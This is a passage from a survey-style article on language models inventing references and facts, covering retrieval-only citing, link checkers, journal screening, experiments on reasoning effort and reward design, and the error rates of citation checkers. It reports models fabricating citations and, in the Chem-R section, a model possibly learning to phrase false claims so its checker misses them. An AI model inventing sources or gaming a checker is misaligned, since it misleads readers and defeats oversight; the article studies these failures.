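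About a quarter of the references that the pipeline flagged in the collected set were real, so a person still has to review its flags. In the altered set, 1,500 of the 2,500 fakes are real papers with changed authors or publication details, and Shi and colleagues don't report a separate result for works that don't exist at all. The memory stage also accepts close matches, so a reference that differs by one word from a verified one might score above 0.92 and skip the strict title check.

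### Citing only what the harness has retrieved

A check for fabricated references can come at three points:

- Before writing: the harness retrieves documents, and the model can cite only those.
- After writing: the harness checks the references in the model's draft.
- At submission: a journal or conference checks the references in a manuscript.

In the strictest form of the first design, the harness searches a database, numbers the results and passes them to the model. The model cites a document by writing its number, and the harness inserts the stored record. The model never writes a title, an author or a link, so it can't invent one. If it writes "12" when there are ten documents, the harness can reject the number. This is what developers mean when they say their system rules out fabricated references "by construction". *PaperClaw* (2026), a system that writes research papers, applies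 the same idea by checking each reference against two indexes and giving the writing model only those that pass.

Sadeghi and Khajavi report in *Lab Notes* that their organization, FirstPrinciples, changed its literature search tool so that a fixed registry, rather than the model, supplied the reference list for each physics report. The organization's checker flagged 12 of 725 references before the change, including two that were entirely invented, and 2 of 907 after it, neither entirely invented. Between the two runs, the checker also switched to matching references by web address, which may account for part of the improvement. Two invented references are also too few to show how large the effect was.

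The company behind SciWeave, a research assistant, makes the strongest claim for this design. SciWeave retrieves papers from OpenAlex and then has a language model write an answer from them. *Zero hallucinated citations*, by Koellinger and Ugot, tests the company's own product on 100 biomedical and neuroscience questions from ScholarQABench, a public benchmark. SciWeave fabricated none of the papers it cited, while GPT-5.2 fabricated 59% of its citations and Claude Opus 4.6 fabricated 62%.

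Neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude had search tools. The seller defends this by saying that most researchers use such models that way, but both models' developers offer web search. The test therefore shows that retrieval produces better references than memory, but it doesn't show that SciWeave is better than a leading model with search. The seller also says the result covers "thousands" of papers, although 100 answers with 9.9 citations each contain only about 990 citations. The scorer counted a citation as hallucinated if it could not find it in a reference index, so any real papers missing from that index would have inflated the other models' rates.

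Aljamaan and Malki (2024) found a similar gap in an older academic comparison, *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*. They asked six chatbots for ten references on each of ten medical prompts and scored the errors. The research tools Elicit and SciSpace tied for the best score, 1, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing tied for the worst, 11. Bing had web search, so search alone did not prevent errors.

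The guarantee ensures only that the cited document exists, not that it supports the claim. In its own results, SciWeave scored just 48% on citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages contribute support. The guarantee also doesn't cover sentences without a citation or the quality of the documents. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) calls an existence check "necessary but insufficient", so it also checks the bibliographies of the cited papers, because a real paper can cite works that don't exist.

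The guarantee no longer holds if the model can write references freely. Many commercial products search the web but may still let the model write links itself, so it can mix retrieved links with invented ones.

### Checking links after the model writes them

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often AI systems cite hallucinated links. It tested eight models with search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, on 100 research questions from the DRBench benchmark. A link counted as hallucinated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. If it did not open but the archive had a copy, it counted as stale, because the page had once existed.

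Each system hallucinated between 3% and 13% of its links. Rao and colleagues report a total of 53,090 links, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes systems they left out of the analysis.

| | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
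| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Together, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with search. But Google's agent produced nearly three quarters of the agents' links and raised the combined rate. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with search, including all four of OpenAI's own. The evidence that deep research increases fabrication therefore comes only from Google's agent, which had a far higher rate than Google's model with ordinary search. With 113 links per report, the agent invented about 15 in each.

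A search index contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that takes its links from search results should occasionally cite a stale one. OpenAI's four models with search cited no stale links, and none of their links that failed to open had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models may not have taken the failed links from search results. They suspect that OpenAI's agent did better because it may cite only pages it has visited, which would be close to the first design, but they could not inspect its software.

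Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page it missed counts as hallucinated once it goes offline. They expect an undercount mainly because they left out links to sites that block automated visitors. But when they opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 99.7% led to working sites.

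They then gave three models an 83-line link checker called urlhealth. It tries to open each link and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. The models answered 435 expert-written questions and could replace faulty links over several rounds. The table shows the share of links that did not open.

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
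| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

This is strong evidence that a simple check can remove most broken links, whether invented or stale. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. But when 600 similar links were checked in a browser, 89% led to working sites. urlhealth doesn't test whether a working link leads to the right page.

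The method also depends on the model acting on the results. In an early trial, the small model gpt-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of the links in its final answers still did not work. A harness that deleted flagged links itself would not have this problem.

All the models in this study are now old, and newer ones may fabricate fewer citations for such checks to remove. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian-language news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references.

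### Screening at submission

Journals can't control which software authors use, but they can check submissions. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a senior editor at the medical journal *The Lancet*, said its automated screening can flag references missing from existing databases. Editors then investigate anything doubtful. If they find inappropriate hallucinated citations, they reject the paper, even if acceptance is already under way. Kleinert added that current tools can't always detect realistic fakes.

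Some journals also punish the authors. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports the rules the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced in October 2026. The journal will reject any manuscript with fabricated references, withdraw the acceptance if the paper has been accepted but not published, and retract the paper if it has been published. It will also bar every author from its society's journals for three to five years, or permanently in serious cases. The journal's definition of fabrication includes real references that don't match what the text says about them.

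Screening covers references from any source, including those that a person invented, and the penalties give authors a reason to check their own work first. It is also the last stage the text passes through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) found that preprint moderation and journal publication catch only a fraction of non-existent references. An author can also run the same kind of checker before submitting, delete whatever it flags and pass the screening without changing any claims.

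### What happens to the claim

A harness can eliminate fabricated citations without reducing the number of false statements, because deleting a citation leaves its sentence in place. Suppose an answer makes ten claims with one citation each, and three of the citations are invented. Deleting those three brings the rate of fabricated citations to zero, but the three claims remain, and readers have lost the clearest warning that the model may have made them up.

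Rao and colleagues counted links rather than claims, so their experiment leaves this question open. GPT-5.1 produced about 46 links per question in their main test and proposed only 11 in the test with the checker. The first number may include pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite, so the two numbers are hard to compare. If the model did drop many of its links, some claims may have lost their only source.

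Removing the claim along with the citation is safer, but it can remove true statements, because models attach invented references to those too. A harness can instead look for a real source. FirstPrinciples' tool removes references that it can't verify, checks whether the remaining ones support their claims, and can search for replacements when they don't. Because this search starts from a claim the model has already written, it may return a paper that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

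A third option is to mark where a source is missing. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) tested two commercial models by giving them real papers to cite and asking them to cover some topics that had no source. Under ordinary instructions, the models fabricated up to 25% of their citations and never flagged a missing source. Under Paper Pilot's rules, which tie each claim to approved evidence, the same models fabricated no citations and marked the missing sources with placeholders. The researchers were testing their own system, and the result depends on the models following rules given in a prompt. Still, the placeholders show the writer which claims to support or remove before anyone else reads the text.

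## Whether reasoning changes the rate when the model stays the same

Deleting an invented reference leaves its claim in the text, so the text's accuracy still depends on the model. It remains unclear whether reasoning makes a model's claims less accurate, because most studies compare different models. A reasoning model and a standard model usually differ in their training data, training rewards and length of training, and any of these could change how often a model makes things up.

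Their answers can also differ in how detailed they are. Yu and colleagues cite *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a 2025 paper in which two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, hallucinated more in long answers than selected standard models did. But the models gave different amounts of detail, and a more detailed answer has more claims that can be wrong. For the pairs of models that Yao and colleagues compared, nobody separately measured how well each model reasoned, so the models that lost factual accuracy may not have become better at reasoning.

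### What a fair test requires

Yu and colleagues set out what a study must show to establish that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual accuracy. One specified change has to raise reasoning ability and lower factual reliability. If Δ*R* is the resulting change in a model's reasoning score and Δ*F* the change in its factual score, with higher scores better on both, the study must find that

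Δ*R* > δ*R* and Δ*F* < −δ*F*

The margins δ*R* and δ*F* are the smallest gain and loss that matter, and the researchers must choose them before the test. With both margins at two points, a change that adds ten points in mathematics would count if it takes five points off factual accuracy, but not if it takes off only one. The statistical uncertainty must also be small enough to show that both changes exceed their margins at once.

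To test whether reasoning changes the hallucination rate, a study has to keep everything else the same. If it tests how a model answers, it must use one trained model and change one setting. If it tests training, it must start every version from the same base model and keep the other training choices constant. The same grader must score every version on the same questions. The study also has to measure reasoning ability directly, since a longer reasoning text or the label "reasoning model" doesn't show that a model reasons better.

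Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this criterion, 34 from their collection of 312 papers and developers' reports and 24 from further searches. None met it, even without the requirements for margins and statistical reporting. Li and Ng's FSPO, for example, trains a model in mathematics and factual accuracy at the same time, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Yu and colleagues conclude that the question is open, and a study's failure to meet the criterion does not show that reasoning is harmless.

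The criterion also covers only cases where better reasoning comes with more invented facts. A training method that makes a model invent more facts without improving its reasoning doesn't meet the criterion, even though its users are no better off.

*The Reasoning Trap*, by Yin and colleagues, probably comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. They trained a small model on math problems, and as its math improved, it more often responded as if it had used tools it did not have. Yu and colleagues treat this as a failure of action, which differs from misstating a fact. That distinction is weak when the model makes up a restaurant's address, because the address is also a false claim about the world. A stronger objection is that the experiment had no matched control. Comparing a model before and after training shows the effect of the training as a whole. To attribute the change to better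 reasoning, Yin and colleagues would have needed a second copy that trained for as long on the same problems without getting better at math. They did compare two matched training runs, one with written reasoning and one without, but in those runs they measured ability by success with tools, not by reasoning.

### One model at several levels of effort

A simpler test keeps the model the same and changes only its reasoning effort. *HalluWorld* does this in simulated worlds. In its grid task, the model gets descriptions of rooms with objects, doors, fire and water, and answers 839 questions about them, such as which squares a rising flood will have covered by a later step. In its terminal task, the model gets the record of a software job, up to 60,000 characters long, and answers 529 questions about what happened. Some of these have no answer in the record, and the model should reply that it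 can't tell.

The table shows the share of questions that each model got wrong. The terminal figures are calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.5, grid | Claude Sonnet 4.6, grid | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 4.8% | 7.2% | 13.6% | 20.8% |
| Low | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 19.7% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 17.8% |
| High | 4.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
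| Highest | – | 8.1% | 4.7% | 13.8% |

On the grid, reasoning effort mainly affected Sonnet's answers about cause and effect. Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse on these questions with reasoning on. *HalluWorld* suggests that predicting what will happen gives a model more chances to invent intermediate events. The effect does not occur in all models, since GPT-5.5 got about a quarter of these questions wrong at every setting.

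The terminal task gives the opposite result. Sonnet's errors fell steadily, by a third in all, and GPT-5.5's fell by more than half as soon as reasoning was turned on. In *HalluWorld*'s chess task, reasoning cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3% and Sonnet's from 39.7% to 19.8%. One chess question lists dozens of moves without showing the board and asks how many black pieces were captured, and a model that has to answer immediately can't keep a running count.

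These gains may overstate how much reasoning reduces hallucination. Models without reasoning could write only 256 tokens, or pieces of text, while reasoning models had about 16,000, so part of the gain may come from the higher limit. *HalluWorld* also counts any false claim about its simulated worlds as a hallucination, including a miscounted capture. Many researchers would call that a reasoning error, the kind of mistake that reasoning should fix.

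Reasoning had much less effect on abstention. GPT-5.5 recognized 81% of the unanswerable terminal questions with reasoning off, 77% at medium effort, 84% at high and 79% at the highest setting. There were only about a hundred such questions, so these differences amount to a few answers each. On the other terminal questions, its error rate fell from about 12% to less than 1%. At the highest setting, nearly all its remaining mistakes were definite answers to unanswerable questions.

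### Recalling facts from memory

*HalluWorld* gives the model all the information it needs. More thinking helps less reliably when a model has to answer from memory. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how much computation 14 reasoning models used before answering. They tested the models without web access on SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric (which reflects questions people really ask) and FRAMES (which requires combining several facts). For most models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy.

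Hallucination did not rise or fall steadily with thinking time either. Yu and colleagues attribute this to changes in how readily a model answers. A model that thinks longer may attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, and so give both more right answers and more wrong ones, as Gemini 4 Carbon did at higher effort.

Two newer studies report a clear benefit from thinking, even on questions that need only one fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that turning reasoning on let models give correct answers that were otherwise practically out of reach. These questions don't require solving a problem in steps, so the benefit must have another source. One explanation is that the extra text gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer. Another is that writing down related facts helps the model recall the right one. A model that can't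 immediately name a novel's author might first write down the plot, the decade and the publisher, which makes the name a more likely continuation.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between facts a model has stored but can't recall directly and facts it hasn't stored. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts but only about 5% to 15% of the facts not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. These results fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but they also show that some apparent gaps in knowledge are failures of recall.

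Suppose a model can't answer 100 questions without thinking, but has stored the answers to 60 of them. If thinking recovers half of the stored answers and a tenth of the others, the model gains 34 right answers and still can't answer the other 66 questions. The effect of thinking on its hallucination rate depends on whether it guesses on those 66 or declines, and neither study's recall figures measure that.

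The studies are easier to reconcile if most of the benefit comes from turning reasoning on and little comes from extending it. Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning on, whereas Zhao, Hooi and Ng extended the thinking of models that already reasoned. On *HalluWorld*'s terminal task, most of GPT-5.5's improvement likewise came between no reasoning and low effort.

A model that reasons to recall an answer can write down false facts along the way. Gekhman and colleagues found that a final answer is more likely to be wrong when the reasoning before it contains an invented fact, and they improved accuracy by favoring attempts whose stated facts were all correct. Yu and colleagues caution that nobody inserted the false facts on purpose, so the finding does not show that they caused the wrong answers. Harder questions may produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, in which case correcting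 an invented fact would not necessarily correct the answer. Selecting attempts with true facts would still help, because answers that follow invented facts would still be wrong more often.

Yu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 answered the same questions with its thinking mode on and off. The overall result was better with thinking on, although some right answers became wrong. The prompts and the method of choosing words also differed between the modes, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking.

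### Questions about things that do not exist

A model has no stored answer to recall when asked about something that doesn't exist. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) recombines parts of real terms and names into 62,411 invented ones, including "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and excludes any that appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. It asks models whether each thing exists, what it is, when it dates from and where it is found. A response counts as a hallucination if it treats the thing as real.

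The reasoning models did worse than most of the others. The table shows each model's average rate across the four kinds of question, for samples of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names.

| | Average hallucination rate (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 36% |
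| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 49% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71% |

This ranking is poor evidence against reasoning. Jung and Gonen do not class the worst model, Gemma 3 12B, as a reasoning model. They do not class Gemini 2.5 Pro as one either, although *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes the Gemini 2.5 models as thinking by default. The models also differ in developer and size, and size matters because the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 hallucinated more than the 14-billion one. Jung and Gonen did not test the Qwen model from which DeepSeek made its distilled model, so the most useful comparison, between those two, is missing.

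By contrast, in the same study, raising the reasoning effort of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, from low to medium lowered its hallucination rate on all four kinds of question, for both terms and names. When asked where a made-up term came from or was found, the model went along with the question 73% of the time at low effort and 44% at medium.

But these rates include only responses that the model finished. At medium effort it often ran out of space while reasoning, and it finished only 25% of its responses to that question about place. If every unfinished response had ended in a hallucination, the medium-effort rate would have been 86%, well above the rate at low effort. On the meaning of made-up terms, the model finished 80% of its responses at medium effort. Even if all the rest had ended in hallucinations, the rate would have been 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort, so more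 effort reduced hallucination on at least one kind of question. Jung and Gonen do not report rates at high effort, where the model finished few responses.

The wording of the question mattered more than reasoning effort. When asked directly whether a made-up thing existed, GPT-OSS-20B accepted it as real less than 5% of the time. Although the model could often detect that something was wrong, it still answered questions that assumed the thing existed.

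### What the reward checks

If extra thinking doesn't reliably increase invention, the way developers train models to think may matter more. Training in mathematics does not teach a model how best to search its memory. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and found that they did not reason their best by default. They recalled facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction that reasoning models don't need for mathematics or coding. RL that rewarded correct recall also improved it. The same general method can therefore improve factual accuracy, at least as measured by the share of right answers, when the reward covers facts.

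In chemistry, a program can check part of a model's reasoning. A model designing a molecule often writes that the molecule contains a certain functional group, a small cluster of atoms such as a carboxylic acid, and the program can compare that claim with the molecule's structure. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) followed one model, Chem-R, through its training. It counted a claim as invented if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and, where there was one, the reference answer.

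| Stage | What training encouraged | Share of structural claims that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Original general model | No chemistry training yet | 34.7% |
| Supervised training | Imitating worked chemistry examples | 22.1% |
| RL on answers | Correct final answers | 22.6% |
| Further RL | Correct final answers, if the reasoning has no invented claims | 4.3% |

RL on answers alone left Chem-R's hallucination rate almost unchanged, rather than raising it as the case against reasoning training would predict. The rate fell sharply when training stopped rewarding correct answers whose reasoning contained an invented claim. Chem-R performed as well on its tasks as before. Its reasoning also stayed about as long, so a change in the amount of reasoning can't explain the drop, and the new reward is the likelier cause.

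Invented claims often accompanied correct answers, so rewarding only the answer would have reinforced them. On 3,300 requests to produce a molecule from a description, Chem-R gave exactly the right molecule 41% of the time. Nearly a third of those correct responses contained an invented claim, and such claims were hardly more common in wrong responses. In one correct response, the model described nitrogen atoms in a molecule that has none.

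Li and colleagues also tested whether such claims affect the answer. They took 669 correct responses and replaced the functional groups named in the reasoning with wrong ones. Only 5% of the answers became wrong, compared with 41% when they made the same kind of change in the question. Chem-R's answers mostly didn't depend on its statements about functional groups, so training on answers would have done little to correct those statements. Factual questions may differ. If invented facts cause wrong answers there, as the results of Gekhman and colleagues hint, rewarding right answers should indirectly discourage some invention.

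The drop to 4.3% probably overstates the improvement. Li and colleagues trained and tested the model with the same checker, which recognizes only a fixed list of chemical terms. The model could have learned to phrase false claims in ways the checker misses. They also found that the retrained model wrote out the complete answer early in its reasoning in 22% of cases, up from 14%. Its claims could then be accurate because they described a structure it had already chosen, even if they played no part in working out the answer.

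Rewards for factual support also helped in FSPO and MedAgent-R1, but rewarding answers alone had less consistent effects. RL on answers alone lowered factual support in MedAgent-R1 and made Tülu 3 worse at abstaining, while Chem-R hardly changed. These results would be expected if such rewards leave unsupported claims unchecked, so that the rate can rise or fall depending on the task and the model. They fit less well with the idea that reasoning itself causes models to invent claims, because Chem-R kept reasoning as its rate fell.

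None of this is a matched test. The last stage gave Chem-R more training as well as a new reward, and Li and colleagues did not train another copy for the same length of time on answers alone. Yu and colleagues propose randomly assigning different rewards to copies of one base model, with the same data, computation and questions, and repeating the training several times. Researchers would then count false answers, useful answers and needless refusals to distinguish better accuracy from more frequent refusal.

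## How often citation checkers miss fabricated references and reject real ones

Researchers still don't know how reasoning training affects a model's tendency to invent facts, but a citation checker can catch a fabricated reference whichever model wrote it. A checker can err by accepting a fabricated reference (a miss) or by flagging a real one (a false alarm).

Free citation checkers often miss fabricated references and reject real ones. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 correct and 33 problematic, including some with wrong titles, authors or DOIs.

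| | Problematic references missed (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the correct references, and the two that missed the fewest fabricated ones flagged about half. Three documents are too few to rank the tools. Some may also have been at a disadvantage, since HalRef is designed for PDFs in the layout of one group of conferences and HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases.

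### Where the errors come from

Many false alarms occur because a database record is missing or incomplete. Very recent papers, for example, may not be in any database yet. A checker can also misread a reference when extracting it from a PDF, then search for the wrong title. Even when the reference and the record are both correct, they may not match, because the preprint and published version of a paper can differ in year or venue (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026, *CiteAnchor*).

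Two small citation errors can stop the checker that Zhao and colleagues built from confirming a real paper. If the cited year is off by two, the paper can score at most 0.85, which is the minimum for confirmation. One misspelled word in the title is then enough to leave it unconfirmed.

Most misses come from fabrications that borrow parts of a real paper. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their AtomGPT platform's reference checker on 100 fabricated citations that the company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The checker labeled 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and it passed the other six as real. The test included no real citations, so it can't measure how often the checker rejects them.

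AtomGPT scores each reference out of 100, with 60% of the weight on the title, 25% on the authors and 15% on the journal. A fabricated reference with a real title therefore scores 60 even if everything else is invented, which is enough for a partial match. If the tool finds no authors in the reference, it uses the title score in their place, which raises the total to 85, above the 80 needed to pass. Mismatched authors usually reveal a fake. The author match averaged 3.5 out of 100 for citations the tool called likely hallucinated, but 60 for those it passed.

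A checker can reduce both errors by interpreting records more carefully. Tong and colleagues built CiteAnchor, which uses different checks for papers, books and web pages and does not count a missing field in a record as evidence for or against the reference. They tested it on the references that Shi and colleagues had collected from papers and preprints for CiteAudit. When both systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, CiteAnchor caught 81% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the real references, while CiteAudit's pipeline caught 77% and wrongly flagged 4.2%.

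The pipeline's detection rate fell by 18 percentage points when another model replaced the original, Gemini 3 Flash, even though the prompts stayed the same. A checker's published error rate may therefore no longer apply after a developer changes its model.

### Two pipelines checked against other evidence

Large studies of fabricated citations rely on automatic checkers, so their results include the checkers' errors. Zhao and colleagues drew 100 citations from their study, about a third from each of the checker's three labels, and looked them up by hand. A label's precision is the share of its citations that the researchers labeled the same way.

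| Checker's label | Found to exist | Still unresolved | Found to be fabricated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 | 0.88 |

The checker and the researchers agreed on 75 of the 100 references. A harness that deleted only the references labelled "fabricated" would have kept 16 of the sample's 45 fabrications and deleted two of its 37 real references. Deleting the unresolved references too would have removed all 45 fabrications but also six real references.

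The second validation comes from *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the audit of 69,557 citations. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model with web search, checked 75 citations from each of the audit's three categories. It judged all 75 "confirmed" citations to be real, along with 71 of the 75 "probable" ones and 8 of the 75 labelled "hallucinated". These figures include an unknown number of mistakes by the model.

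The middle category, probable citations, matters most for the audit's results. The audit counted only confirmed citations as real in its main hallucination rates, which range from 11% to 57% depending on the model. It therefore appears to have counted probable citations as hallucinated. Nearly all of those in the sample were real, so the true rates are probably lower.

### HALLMARK's common test

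Developers usually test their checkers on different data, which makes the results hard to compare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested many checkers on the same references. Its main collection has 1,490 hallucinated references and 1,036 real ones, most of them to papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Most of the hallucinated references are deliberate alterations of real ones. The rest include references written by language models and 108 from documented incidents.

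The collection has a development set of 1,119 references, a public test set of 831, a hidden test set of 454 and a stress test of 122. The hidden set is not fully independent of the public data, because 109 of its 244 hallucinated references alter papers that also appear there. Two of the four extra sets, with 60 and 448 references, cover newer papers. Another has 500 references from biomedicine and other areas of computing, and the last has 341 citations that ChatGPT wrote.

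*HALLMARK* sorts its 14 error types by the work a person would need to detect them:

- Easy errors need at most one lookup. Examples are a DOI that leads nowhere, a conference that does not exist, "John Doe" as an author and a year in the future.
- Medium errors require comparing several fields. A real title may have another paper's authors, or a real DOI may have invented details.
- Hard errors include a title that is one or two words off, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", and a realistic reference that is wholly invented.

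The table shows selected results on the development set, collected between May and September 2026. The language models answered from memory unless otherwise noted in the table.

| | Hallucinated references caught | Real references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
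| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

Among the independent checkers, the two Claude models best balanced catching hallucinated references with accepting real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught as many hallucinated references as they did, but it also flagged most of the real ones. Nearly all the models had the most trouble with swapped authors and slightly altered titles, which require exact knowledge of the original to detect.

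Searching databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more fabricated references, but it also led the model to flag more real ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. When Kim and colleagues applied a fixed rule that flagged any reference missing from at least one of three databases, it flagged 73% of real references. Requiring the databases to agree that a reference was missing reduced this to 5%.

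The systems in the last two rows of the table use bibtex-updater, a rule-based program. In the combined system, bibtex-updater handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to Claude, which can look them up. The combined system's results are excellent, but Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so they treat its scores as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking.

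Recent papers caused many more false alarms than older ones. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025 as fabricated, compared with 41% of older papers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 60%, compared with 10%. Models tend to flag papers published after their training data ends. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of each group in May, but it flagged 15% of the older papers in September, apparently because the hosted model had changed. Rewording the prompt also changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, but hardly changed how the models ranked.

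The ranking depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. In four of the error types, the reference describes a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference. If flags on these count as false alarms, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the combined system. Such errors are more common in some real collections than in others. Tong and colleagues traced 252 of 423 fake references from CiteAudit to a real work, and 185 of those had only the authors wrong. Of 72 documented cases that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were wholly invented and only three had swapped authors.

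### Why most flags can be wrong

These test sets contain far more bad references than most papers do. When fabrications are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of references are fabricated, and that a checker catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 3% of real references. A paper with 40 references would have on average 0.4 fabricated references and 39.6 real ones. The checker would flag 0.36 fabricated references (0.4 × 0.90) and 1.19 real ones (39.6 × 0.03), so only about 23% of its flags would be correct.

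In general, if a share *π* of references is fabricated, the checker catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the real ones, then

share of flags that are right = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The next table keeps the same imaginary checker and changes only how common fabrications are.

| References that are fabricated | Flags that are right | Accepted references that are fabricated |
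|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 1% |
| 50% | 97% | 9% |

Which error matters more therefore depends on where the checker is used. In a chatbot answer written from memory, where half the references may be invented, nearly all flagged references are fake, but one in eleven accepted references is also fake. In conference papers, almost all accepted references are real, but most flags are false alarms. If the errors were independent, a paper with 40 genuine references would have a 70% chance of at least one flag.

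ICLR, another machine learning conference, had this problem when it screened submissions for 2026. Its system extracted the references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) reports a "significant false positive rate" but gives no number. For example, the system flagged real non-English papers because their titles had been translated into English. If each of the conference's 19,525 submissions had 40 references, the imaginary checker would wrongly flag about 23,000 real references and correctly flag about 7,000 fabricated ones.

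ICLR (2025) treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics, so a false alarm could lead to an unfair accusation of misconduct. Area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, reviewed the flags first, and the program chairs then checked every flagged reference. At least three people examined each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations and let authors appeal. ACL, a conference on language processing, also had experts review every flagged citation before it rejected more than 100 accepted papers in 2026. Reviewing flagged references removes false alarms but doesn't find the fabricated references that the checker failed to flag.

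If 2% of references were hallucinated, only 16% of the references Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged would actually be hallucinated, the best result for an independent checker. The figure is 10% to 11% for the two Claude models and under 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. *HALLMARK* therefore recommends a checker with few false alarms for conferences, where fabrications are rare and reviewers have little time. It recommends one that catches more fabrications when they are common, as in an author's check before submission, or when a miss would have serious consequences and people can review the extra flags. For papers from the past 12 months, it found no checker reliable unless the prompt told the model when its training data ended. Even then, some models declined to judge many references.

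### Legal citations and closed databases

Court filings are harder to check because a citation can be wrong in more ways. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) introduces LePhantomCite, a Princeton University test of 1,300 short legal texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used chatbots. The researchers put errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are statements generated by language models about what a court decided.

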